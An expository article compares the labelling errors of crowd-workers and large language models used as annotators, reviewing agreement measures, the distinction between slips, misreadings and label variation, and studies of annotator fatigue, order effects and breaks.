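# Comparing the annotation errors of crowd-workers and language models

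## How people and language models label data, and what counts as an error

Data annotation means attaching labels to items, such as marking a tweet as hate speech or not, a photograph as a street or a forest, or a pair of sentences as compatible or contradictory. Social scientists use the labels to measure things, such as how much hate speech a platform carries, and developers use them to train and test AI systems. For a long time, experts did most of this work. From about 2008, researchers increasingly turned to crowd-workers, people they recruit and pay through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without giving them long training. Many researchers now use LLM annotators instead. These are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that a researcher prompts to label each item.

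Crowd-workers have a reputation for inconsistency. They get tired, skim the instructions, and give the same item different labels on different days. Whether language models are free of these faults, as people often claim, depends partly on what counts as a fault. Following a label from the instructions to the finished dataset makes this easier to see.

### Labelling by crowd-workers

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects advice on running an annotation project and checks whether published projects follow it. It covers 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. A careful project starts with written guidelines, also called a codebook, that define each label and settle difficult cases. These can run to many pages in expert projects, but in crowdsourcing they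 are usually very short and often fit on the screen where the worker labels the data, which leaves little room for difficult cases. A small team should then run a pilot study, labelling a sample with many awkward items to find gaps in the guidelines early. Klie and colleagues found that publications rarely mention pilot studies or annotator training.

Platforms let a researcher recruit only workers who have completed a minimum number of tasks, or who have had a minimum percentage of their past work accepted. These filters are cheap, but Klie and colleagues cite an analysis by Kummerfeld (2021) that found no clear relation between them and the quality of the labels. Kummerfeld also criticised the filters for pushing workers through large amounts of badly paid work to qualify, and preferred a paid qualification test on a few items from the task itself. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling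 and Design Methods* (2018) describes the common form of this test as a quiz made up entirely of control questions, whose answers the researcher already knows, with a minimum score for entry.

Workers who pass start a session, in which they label one item after another. The researcher hides further control questions among the real items and removes workers who get too many of them wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who labels 400 items would see about 20. If the pool of control questions is small, they repeat, and workers notice and flag them. Such checks therefore measure how well people do only for as long as they don't recognise the questions as checks.

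Several workers usually label each item, and researchers most often combine their answers by majority vote. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) points out that this treats all workers as equally good at the task. Statistical methods that estimate each worker's reliability have existed since 1979, but Klie and colleagues found only three datasets that reported using one. How many errors a vote corrects depends on whether workers err independently. Researchers can also discard contributions after the task. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) groups quality checks by whether they come before, during or after the task. It also warns that participants drop out at different rates under different conditions, which changes who is left.

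In a comparison with a model, "the error rate of crowd-workers" can refer to very different numbers. It might be the error rate of the first person who accepts the task, of a worker who has passed the quiz and the hidden questions, or of the vote of five such workers.

### Labelling by a language model

An LLM annotator also starts from a codebook. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) work through an example project from start to finish. The task is to score how specific students' study goals are in a set of dialogues, from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a promise to read all five assigned articles for the Friday morning tutorial scores 2. Agreement among four annotators with PhD-level expertise was above 0.85, which Fang and colleagues used as a guide to what to expect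 from a model. They advise researchers to set the target before they start, so that they don't keep adjusting the instructions until a number looks good.

Experts label a subset of the data before any model processes it. The researcher keeps these labels out of everything the model receives, including the worked examples in the prompt, because access to the answers would inflate the model's measured performance.

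The prompt has two parts. A system prompt holds the task, the definitions from the codebook and the form that the answer should take. A user prompt holds the item. The model then computes a probability for every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. Fang and colleagues explain the step by analogy with logistic regression:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

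Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that token *i* comes next, *s*ᵢ is that token's score, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. The model computes the score by multiplying **h**, a long list of numbers computed from the whole prompt, entry by entry with **w**ᵢ, a list of learned weights for token *i*, and adding up the products. A token whose weights match **h** well gets a high probability. If the only sensible continuations are "0", "1" and "2", the model is in effect a three-class classifier.

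A setting called temperature controls how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. At zero it takes the most probable token every time; at higher values it draws tokens at random, favouring the probable ones. Suppose the model gives 55% to "1" and 45% to "2". At temperature zero the answer will be "1" every time, and the output won't show that "2" was almost as probable. In practice, answers can still vary a little at zero, for instance because of how the provider's servers schedule their work.

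Fang and colleagues' code sends each dialogue to the model in a separate request, so nothing carries over from one item to the next, unlike in a worker's session. Researchers can also put many items into one prompt to save money. The items in a prompt then form something like a sequence, whose length is called the batch size.

A program then has to extract the label from the model's response, and it can make mistakes because a model asked for a score may return "two", or a paragraph with the score somewhere in it. Fang and colleagues recommend structured output, which forces the response into a fixed format, such as one integer from 0 to 2 with an optional field for the reasoning.

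*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers run human evaluations, labelled some papers by hand and used GPT-4o-mini for the rest, giving the model a few codebook questions at a time. A program checked that each answer had the right type and, if the check failed, ran the full set of prompts again, up to two more times. The study adjusted the wording of the prompts on 26 hand-labelled papers, measured accuracy on 125 others, and reported the model's labels only for questions on which accuracy exceeded 0.75. This procedure is more careful than many, but it still accepts questions on which the model differs from the human label nearly a quarter of the time. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on the use of LLMs for annotation and found that a large fraction recommended it without rigorous validation.

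### Reference labels and agreement

Scoring an annotator requires a reference label, the label that counts as correct, which usually comes from experts or from a majority vote. Reference labels contain mistakes too, so an annotator can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Klie and colleagues list estimates of the share of wrong labels in some widely used datasets: 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (a collection of news text with names marked), 5.8% in the image collection ImageNet, 23.9% in the relation dataset TACRED, and perhaps as many as 30% in GoEmotions, whose labels are emotions.

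When no reference exists, or nobody trusts it, researchers measure inter-annotator agreement, how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage flatters people, since two annotators who choose blindly will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate one would expect by chance. Take two annotators who each label half of a set of tweets as hate speech. Choosing blindly, they would both pick "hate speech" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the tweets and both pick "not hate speech" on another 25%, which makes 50% agreement by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, then kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. They have covered 70% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

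The same 85% agreement gives a much lower kappa when hate speech is rare. If each annotator uses the label for only one tweet in ten, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about 0.17.

Cohen's kappa needs the same two annotators to label every item, and crowd projects hardly ever work that way. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and also with ordered scales. It works from disagreement:

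$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with *D*ₒ the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. In the balanced example that gives 1 − 0.15/0.50, which is again 0.70. (On small samples the two measures differ slightly.)

High agreement between annotators doesn't make their labels right. If every worker counts any insult as hate speech, they will agree with each other but mislabel the insults that aren't hate speech. Klie and colleagues point out that agreement shows the labeling process is reliable, which is necessary for good labels but not sufficient. Labels can also be good when agreement is low, because some tasks have no single right answer.

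### Slips, misreadings and label variation

Disagreement between annotators is easy to count, but it is not the same as error. Uma and colleagues reviewed the sources of disagreement in language and image labelling and found that annotator mistakes caused only a minority of it. Three projects attributed 15%, 25% and 30% of disagreements to annotator error, the last for a set of difficult items in part-of-speech labelling. The 25% comes from OntoNotes, a corpus in which annotators mark which expressions refer to the same thing. The limits of the software and the annotation scheme accounted for 43% of disagreements there, and real ambiguity in the language for 31%.

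The image dataset LabelMe shows how a labeling scheme can cause disagreement. Its eight categories include "inside city", "street" and "tall building", and a photograph of a city street with a tall building fits all three. When Uma and colleagues merged the eight into three broader categories, the same workers' majority label matched the reference label 95% of the time, 18 percentage points more than before.

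A label may differ from the reference for several reasons. A *slip* is a wrong label from an annotator who understood the rule but failed to apply it to that item. A *misreading* is a wrong label from an annotator who applied a rule other than the intended one. *Label variation* occurs when different labels for one item are each defensible, so none is an error. The term comes from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right, and distinguished it from errors such as slips of attention.

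An invented tweet reads, "Oh great, a family of immigrants is moving in next door. There goes the neighbourhood." Under the guidelines, a post is hate speech if its author expresses hostility to people because of their origin, but not if the author is mocking such hostility. The experts who set the reference label thought the author was making fun of prejudiced neighbours and chose "not hate speech", but three crowd-workers chose "hate speech".

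One of them knows about the exception for mockery and has applied it correctly all morning, but makes a slip by skimming this tweet, noticing "immigrants" and "there goes the neighbourhood", and picking the wrong label. Another never took in the exception and thinks the rule covers any post containing hostile words, whatever the author meant by them. This is a misreading of the rule, and the worker will repeat it with the next joke of this kind. The third understands the rule correctly, but reads "Oh great" as sarcasm aimed at the family and thinks the author's hostility is sincere. Nothing in the tweet rules this out, so the worker has made no mistake, and the reference label records one of two reasonable interpretations.

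In the dataset these are the same label. They come apart only when one looks beyond it:

| | Asked about the tweet again | On similar tweets | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Changes the label | Mostly correct | A second look, or other workers' votes |
| Misreading | Keeps the label and cites the wrong rule | Wrong in the same way | Clearer guidelines, or training |
| Label variation | Keeps the label, with a reason that others can accept | Depends on the tweet | Nothing needs fixing; keep both labels |

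One can define all of this for an LLM annotator without assuming that it understands anything. If a model usually labels mocking tweets correctly but gives the wrong label on one run, the error is a slip. If it labels hostile wording "hate speech" even when an exception in the prompt applies, it has followed a different rule from the intended one.

Errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors scatter across items and annotators, so combining labels tends to cancel them out, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, which lean the same way on the same kind of item. Uma and colleagues cite Reidsma and Carletta's (2008) argument that disagreement does little harm to a machine-learning system as long as it behaves like random noise, but becomes a problem when it follows patterns that reveal the annotators' biases.

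Slips are often random errors and misreadings systematic ones, but not always. Slips on the tweet about the neighbours are likely to go in one direction, because a hurried reader is far more likely to mistake it for hate speech than to overlook real hate speech. A majority of five hurried readers could therefore choose the wrong label. Conversely, if each worker misreads the guidelines differently, the misreadings mostly cancel out across the crowd. When one model labels the whole dataset, there are no other annotators to cancel out its misreadings.

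### The VariErr test

Telling error from variation requires asking annotators for more than a label. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for doing this in natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 premise-hypothesis pairs. They could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

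At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 reasons again, without the writers' names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments, including everyone's judgments of their own reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label on an item as an error if none of the people who had given it still thought their own reason for it made sense.

Annotators approved 88.6% of their own earlier labels and reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators approved 82.8%. If each distinct label on an item is counted once, 749 of the 878 labels passed the annotators' own review, so about 15% were errors by this definition. Agreement, measured with a version of alpha for sets of labels, was 0.35 at the start. It rose to 0.50 after annotators removed their own labels that they had rejected, and to 0.69 when only peer-approved labels counted.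 Much of the original disagreement was therefore error, but a good deal of it was not, since items still had 1.5 labels on average after self-review.

One annotator labeled a pair about Jesuits in Asia "entailment", with the reason that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. The reason appears to belong to another item, and all four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it. In another pair, the premise put the price of a newspaper insert at perhaps as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator withdrew the label on review, while two of the other three accepted it. The label is therefore an error under the strict definition, though a definition based on peers would have kept it.

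There are two reasons not to apply the 15% to crowd-workers. First, the annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors, and each spent about 26 hours on the task in the first round alone. Second, other researchers had collected the items because people disagreed about them, which makes errors more likely than on ordinary material.

Another weakness of self-review is that it catches slips much better than misreadings. Someone who misunderstands the rule in the first round will probably still misunderstand it a month later and approve the label again. Self-review may catch some misreadings, because annotators see one another's reasons before they judge, but a misreading that all four share would pass both tests. Of the categories in the table above, VariErr separates slips from variation fairly well, but misreadings end up in both groups.

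Weber-Genzel and colleagues also had GPT-4 review the labels by estimating how probable it was that each reason made sense for its label. They used these estimates to rank the labels from most to least suspect. Of the top 100 labels, 46 were errors, compared with 47 when the labels were ranked by the other annotators' judgments and about 15 in a random order. Over the whole ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse than the annotators, with an average precision of 31.3% against 46.5%. The study did not test how well a model reviews its own labels and reasons.

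### The claim that models avoid these errors

The contrast between fallible workers and steady models often appears as a passing remark in papers about something else. A clear instance is in Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Listing the advantages of language models as annotators, they write that models avoid "challenges inherent to human factors, such as fatigue and guideline misinterpretation". The paper is not naive about models. The same introduction mentions that they amplify biases and that they can struggle where a task needs deep context or specialist knowledge. Its main contribution, a statistical test for when a model may replace human annotators, doesn't depend on the remark at all. But the remark is a fair statement of what many people believe, and it contains four separate premises:

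- Workers tire: the quality of their labels declines with sustained work, and rest restores it.
- Models do not tire.
- Workers misread guidelines.
- Models do not misread guidelines.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. Calderon and colleagues cite two sources for the sentence, but neither gives it much support.

The survey by Uma and colleagues partly supports the premise that workers misread. It attributes some disagreement to misunderstandings and presents annotator error as evidence about people's attention and their grasp of the task. However, it doesn't separate misreadings from slips in the 15%, 25% and 30% figures, so it gives no rate for misreading. It lists annotator errors, interface problems, faulty annotation schemes, ambiguity, difficulty and subjectivity as sources of disagreement, but not fatigue. The survey appeared in 2021, before LLM annotators were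 in common use, and covers disagreement among people.

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models the beginnings of number sequences that more than one rule can produce. For example, 7, 11, 15 might continue with 19, if each term is four more than the last, or with another 15 under a less obvious rule. They asked a model for the next number in one request and for the rule in a separate request. The two answers were consistent 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Valid answers picked at random would have been consistent between 9% and 15% of the time.

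Those models were far more consistent than chance. But the study had no human annotators or labelling guidelines and did not measure performance over a long run of work, so it doesn't directly test any of the four premises. Its results do count slightly against the claim. GPT-4 gave a number and a rule that contradicted each other in nearly one case in five, even at temperature zero, which Bartsch and colleagues chose as the best case for consistency. They also told the models to choose at random whenever several rules fitted. Doing so in both requests should have made the models less consistent, but the instruction made little difference, possibly because the models didn't follow it.

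Klie and colleagues list tiredness among the reasons why labels may drift over the course of a project, along with carelessness, distraction, changes to the guidelines and practice. This list is part of a definition and not a measurement. Workers who are learning the task may also improve with practice at the same time as they tire. Fang and colleagues advise that a prompt which seems ambiguous to people will almost certainly confuse a model as well. If that's right, the premise that models do not misread guidelines is doubtful, but this is practical advice and they report no experiment to support it.

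### What it would mean for a model to have the same fault

If a model's labels get worse towards the end of a long prompt, people can disagree about whether to call this fatigue even if they agree on all the facts, because two failures can be alike in at least three senses.

Crowd-workers and language models can leave the same pattern in their labels. A drop in accuracy over the sequence looks the same on a graph whether the labels came from a worker in the third hour or from a model on the eightieth item of a batch. A researcher who has only the dataset can see this pattern but not its cause.

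Fatigue here means a decline in performance that sustained work causes and rest reverses. A model that processes each item in a separate request does no sustained work whose effects could carry over to the next item. If a model's labels get worse within one long prompt, the cause is presumably the length of the prompt or the other items in it.

Splitting the job into shorter stretches might also help both the worker and the model, though an hour's break would help only the worker.

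Misreading can be divided in the same way, though people and models may be closer here. A worker who skipped the exception for mockery and a model that follows the usual meaning of "hate speech" in its training data will both mislabel the tweet about the neighbours and others like it. The causes may also be similar, since a worker who skips the exception probably falls back on the everyday meaning of the phrase. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-study by Bayerl and Paul (2011) in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement among annotators. Fang and colleagues regard precise, unambiguous instructions as essential for both people and models, so a rewritten codebook might well help both.

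"Human factors", the phrase that Calderon and colleagues use, refers to the causes of errors, such as fatigue, and a language model doesn't get tired. But a researcher who picks a model over a crowd for this reason is hoping for better labels, so the pattern of errors matters more than their causes. A model could lack every human cause of error and still leave the same errors in the data.

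## Fatigue in human annotators

People who prefer models because workers tire assume that workers' labels get worse over a stretch of work. Labels can change between the first item and the last for several reasons, but fatigue leaves a different pattern from the others. Because rest reverses fatigue, accuracy in a timestamped log of labels should fall during a session, return to its starting level the next day, and fall again.

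| | During a session | At the start of the next one | Other signs in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls | Accuracy has recovered | |
| Boredom | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy has recovered | People quit early; a change of task helps as much as rest |
| Satisficing (doing just enough for the work to pass) | Accuracy stays near the minimum that the researcher accepts | No change | Quick answers, long runs of one label |
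| Learning | Accuracy rises or holds | The gain remains | Less time per item |
| Changing standards | Often no trend | One label has become more or less common | The worker disagrees with their own earlier labels |
| Influence of the preceding item | No trend | No trend | Each label depends partly on the one before |

Boredom is hard to separate from fatigue because a coffee break relieves both. Learning can hide fatigue completely, because the two effects may offset each other and leave an annotator's performance unchanged over time.

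In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. One of them applied the label to 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in one batch and to 10.0% in the next, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's standard changed between the two days rather than during the work, possibly because the first batch had already been analysed by then.

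To detect a fall in accuracy, a researcher needs reference labels spread through the session and items in random order, since otherwise a cluster of hard items at the end looks like fatigue. Researchers without reference labels sometimes check annotators' pace instead. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of short stories, and the researchers plotted the time each person took per pair to look for fatigue. They kept the data of one unusually quick annotator partly because that person's pace held steady. A steady pace rules out rushing at the end, but a tired reader can spend the usual time on a story and take in less of it.

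Developers train AI models partly on preference data, in which a person records which of two model outputs is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the available datasets often have timestamps but usually lack information on time on task, breaks and workload, and don't reliably identify the rater. As a result, often nobody can check even how fast a rater worked.

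### Nine million annotations on Mechanical Turk

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of annotator fatigue, analysed about nine million annotations made on Amazon Mechanical Turk for Visual Genome, a collection of images with written descriptions and questions. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked other people's questions and answers, 50 at a time. Only workers in the United States with an approval rating of 95% could take part, and they were paid about $6 an hour.

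Hata and colleagues studied only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours, and followed each from the first task to the last. They expected a marked decline.

| Task | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Their share of all annotations | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing image descriptions | 657 | 94.5% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
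| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 70.5% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 66.3% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' performance changed by only about 3 percentage points, up or down, so the level average did not come from large gains by some workers offsetting large losses by others. Checkers also got faster, from 4.5 seconds per judgement to 3.4.

The reference was a majority vote of three workers. Hata and colleagues compared 1,000 of these votes with their own judgement, and 98.2% matched. They also sent 15,000 items to new voters six months later, and the majority decision was the same for 99.3%. The measure slightly favours the checkers, because the majority probably included the worker's own vote.

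Workers can also put in less effort without becoming less accurate, because the same bland phrase written about every photograph will usually be correct. Hata and colleagues therefore measured the share of distinct pairs of neighbouring words in consecutive tasks. It fell slightly, from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions and answers. They classed about 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers as satisficing because these workers repeated themselves much more than the rest.

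The study is a poor test of fatigue within a session because it measures time as a percentage of all the tasks a worker ever did, which may cover weeks or months. Suppose someone works ten two-hour sessions, and is right 92% of the time in the first hour of each and 84% in the second. Every tenth of that history averages 88%, so the graph is flat. The data are good evidence that workers don't wear out over months of the same task, but accuracy could fall every afternoon and recover overnight without the graph showing it.

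### Whether workers aim for the pass mark

Quality might also have stayed steady because workers had learned the minimum needed to pass and did no more. To test this, Hata and colleagues recruited new workers to judge whether descriptions fitted images, in tasks of 58 judgements that included three control questions. Each worker's rating was the percentage of the last 30 control questions they had answered correctly. One group needed a rating of 96% for their work to pass, which allowed one mistake, and the other needed 70%. Half the workers in each group could see their rating and the pass mark. The 1,134 workers made 676,628 judgements.

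Neither the pass mark nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. With a 70% pass mark, workers averaged 93.6% when they could see the mark and 93.3% when they couldn't. With a 96% pass mark, the averages were 95.2% and 94.2%. If workers had been satisficing, or doing only enough to pass, their accuracy should have fallen towards 70% under the lower mark, especially when they could see it.

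The pass mark affected how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they had to keep a rating of 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it instead of trying harder. Almost all of the 300 who could see the 70% mark carried on even after falling below it, and many climbed back above 96%.

Workers' early accuracy helped predict their later accuracy. Hata and colleagues took the question writers who had completed at least 200 tasks, probably around 70 people, and predicted each person's accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks. Predicting the overall average for everyone was off by 6.9 percentage points, while using each worker's own average on their first five tasks, about 20 minutes of work, was off by 3.4. Accuracy therefore differed more between workers than it changed within each worker over time, so a researcher would gain more from choosing workers well than from worrying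 about fatigue, at least on this kind of task.

### Tired workers can leave

Workers who quit could make these results look better than they are. The average could stay level simply because weak workers dropped out while strong ones stayed, but Hata and colleagues ruled out this explanation by comparing each worker's performance at the end with the same worker's performance at the start.

The cut-off at 100 tasks is a more serious problem. It removes three quarters of the people who wrote descriptions and about 95% of the people in the other two tasks, including anyone who got tired after forty minutes and never came back. This matters less to researchers building a huge dataset, because the people who stayed did at least two thirds of the work. But in a survey-like study, hundreds of people each label one batch, and the result doesn't describe workers like them.

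People may also stop before their accuracy drops. Hata and colleagues suggest that they saw no fatigue because Mechanical Turk workers can take a break or switch tasks whenever they like. They contrast this with research on US Air Force crews, whose performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts. If they are right, crowd-workers do tire, but they produce few labels while tired because they are free to stop. Paying them only for a completed four-hour sitting would remove that safeguard against fatigued work.

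The pass-mark experiment is weak evidence that tired workers leave, even though many people left when their ratings fell. The median worker in the pilot study was right 95.5% of the time. A worker with 95% accuracy has about a 45% chance of making two or more mistakes on 30 control questions, and two mistakes are enough to fall below the 96% mark. Most of the 200 who quit were probably ordinary workers who had a little bad luck and didn't want to risk a rejection, whether or not they were tired.

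### The fiftieth tweet

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied the labels of 908 Americans from the platform Prolific, each of whom had judged 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language in one short session. The later a tweet came in the session, the less often people applied either label. Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

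Beck and colleagues offer fatigue or boredom only as a possible explanation. They measured how often people used the labels, but not whether the labels were right. A bored annotator might click "no" to get through the batch. An annotator might also grow used to coarse language, or start out too strict and settle into a better reading of the category, in which case the later labels would be more accurate.

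The order of the tweets is a bigger problem. Tweets were randomly assigned to batches and randomly ordered within them, but everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. If slightly milder tweets happened to fall near the end, the graph would slope downwards even if the annotators didn't change how they labelled. Beck and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

Their significance tests probably understate the problem. The standard error they report for the hate-speech trend is what one gets by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. There were only 3,000 tweets, though, with about 15 labels each in the same position. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

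$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of labels per tweet and ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between tweets. If ρ is one third, which is a guess, the factor is about 2.4. The hate-speech trend could then easily be chance, while the trend for offensive language would narrowly survive.

Two of the study's five versions of the task come close to testing for fatigue. In both, annotators judged all 50 tweets for one label and then the same 50 for the other, so they had already made 50 judgements when they began the second pass. When hate speech came second, its rate fell by almost 6 points over the pass, the steepest decline for hate speech in any version. When offensive language came second, its rate fell by less than one point, although fatigue should have affected both labels. Across all five versions and both labels, the trend was significant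 in only five of ten cases.

In earlier work by the same group, putting the two questions on separate screens instead of one changed the rates by five to seven points. Page layout therefore made more difference than the whole length of the batch.

Having annotators work through the same items in different orders would separate the effects of the annotator's state from those of the item. The protocol for *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a randomised trial in 44 English breast screening centres, uses this design. Two experts read each batch of 30 to 50 women's mammograms, and in half the batches one of them reads in reverse order, so the images one reader sees last are the ones the other sees first.

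### Ten weeks of falling agreement

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest published decline, from a much smaller project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in that language. After training on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of about 500 between mid-March and late May. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and the fifth.

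The study uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. If all five labels count, chance agreement is 20%, and the students' agreement fell from about 94% of judgements to about 68%. The Mechanical Turk data shows no drop nearly this large.

Abdulmumin and colleagues tested several explanations for the collapse in agreement. Harder tweets were not the cause, since neither a tweet's length nor doubt about its language made much difference to agreement. Haste was not the cause either. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, and their pace had levelled off before agreement collapsed. The time between one label and the next was also almost the same whether the students agreed on a tweet or not.

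They did find longer runs of the same label, which they read as a sign of labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. These numbers need a baseline. If tweets come in no particular order and a fraction *p*ₖ of them gets label *k*, the average run has length

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

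About 15% of tweets in the finished dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets even if the students were fully attentive. A student who came to label 55% of tweets neutral and 38% negative would average 1.8. The longer runs show that two students' labelling had changed, but inattention or a shift in where they drew the line between negative and neutral could explain them equally well. The students disagreed most about that line throughout.

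By far the strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly.

A kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task whose main distinction the researchers themselves call ambiguous. For each of 901 tweets, all three students entered their labels within the same minute, which suggests that they often worked through the list side by side. The annotation tool hid their labels from one another, but it couldn't record whether they talked. If they discussed the awkward tweets as they worked, that would explain the high agreement, and some of the later decline would then have happened because they stopped doing so.

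The effect of timing is also hard to separate from other changes over the ten weeks. The three labels for a tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. The later batches also fell near assignment deadlines and the end of the semester. Pressure from other work, fading memory of the training, or standards that each student had revised alone could have lowered agreement.

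Fatigue in the strict sense is one of the weaker explanations for the drop in agreement. Agreement was lowest in the later batches, when the students took more and longer rests, which should have helped. Settling the question would require measuring accuracy within single sittings, which the project can't do because it has no independent reference labels.

Annotators can feel more worn down by a task without agreeing any less. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. The second time, they took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, and agreement between annotators barely changed (alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327). Yet they rated the workload about a fifth higher on a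 standard questionnaire, with more effort and frustration, and thought less of their own performance. A question-and-answer session after the first round may have helped keep agreement from falling.

### The influence of the preceding item

Some of the change that looks like fatigue may come from the order of the items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that an annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective and got a lower score than it otherwise might have.

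In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether a worker's previous label affects the next one. They predicted each label from the item's expert label and the label the worker had given to the preceding item. If only the current item matters, the previous label should not improve the prediction.

In three of the four datasets that Mathur and colleagues studied, a worker's previous answer helped predict the next one. When workers judged which of two events in a text happened first, those who were reasonably accurate tended to alternate, and their odds of repeating an answer were about 43% lower than expected from the item alone. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, the odds were 16% lower. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the cause may be contrast, as in the Estonian case, or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a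 "no" is due after a "yes".

When crowd-workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, each score was pulled slightly towards the previous one. Mathur and colleagues checked whether this pull changed as each worker rated 100 sentences. Among reliable workers, its coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of the sitting to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. The pull did not weaken among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still settling on how to use the scale early on. Fatigue would be expected to strengthen the pull over time.

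Averaging over more workers doesn't remove the influence of the previous item if they all see the same order. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one, and the gap was still 0.12 after averaging 15 workers. This is a systematic error in each translation's score. Giving each worker a separate random order turns it into random error, which averaging can reduce. The Estonian annotators each had their own order, so the effect may have lowered their agreement without biasing the results for any one text.

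### Breaks and session limits

If tiredness lowers accuracy, breaks should raise it. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2013), Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk. The three jobs were rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether two database entries referred to the same thing, and identifying the subject of an image, and each had at least an hour of work available. For each job, thirty workers had no breaks, thirty had breaks with a short game in which they could gamble some of their earnings, and thirty had breaks with a comic to read. The researchers measured accuracy with control questions.

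The breaks mainly changed how long people stayed. On the Wikipedia job, the regression implies that workers with the game did about three times as many tasks as those without breaks, and workers with the comic about four and a half times as many. The comic also made people stay longer on the database entries, but the game made them leave sooner on the quick image job. Accuracy and speed improved slightly, but not significantly.

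Thirty workers per group is too few to detect a difference of two or three points in accuracy. The workers were also free to leave, so those who felt worst had probably gone. Boredom explains the result at least as well as fatigue does, because a comic strip gives workers very little rest but does give them a change from the task.

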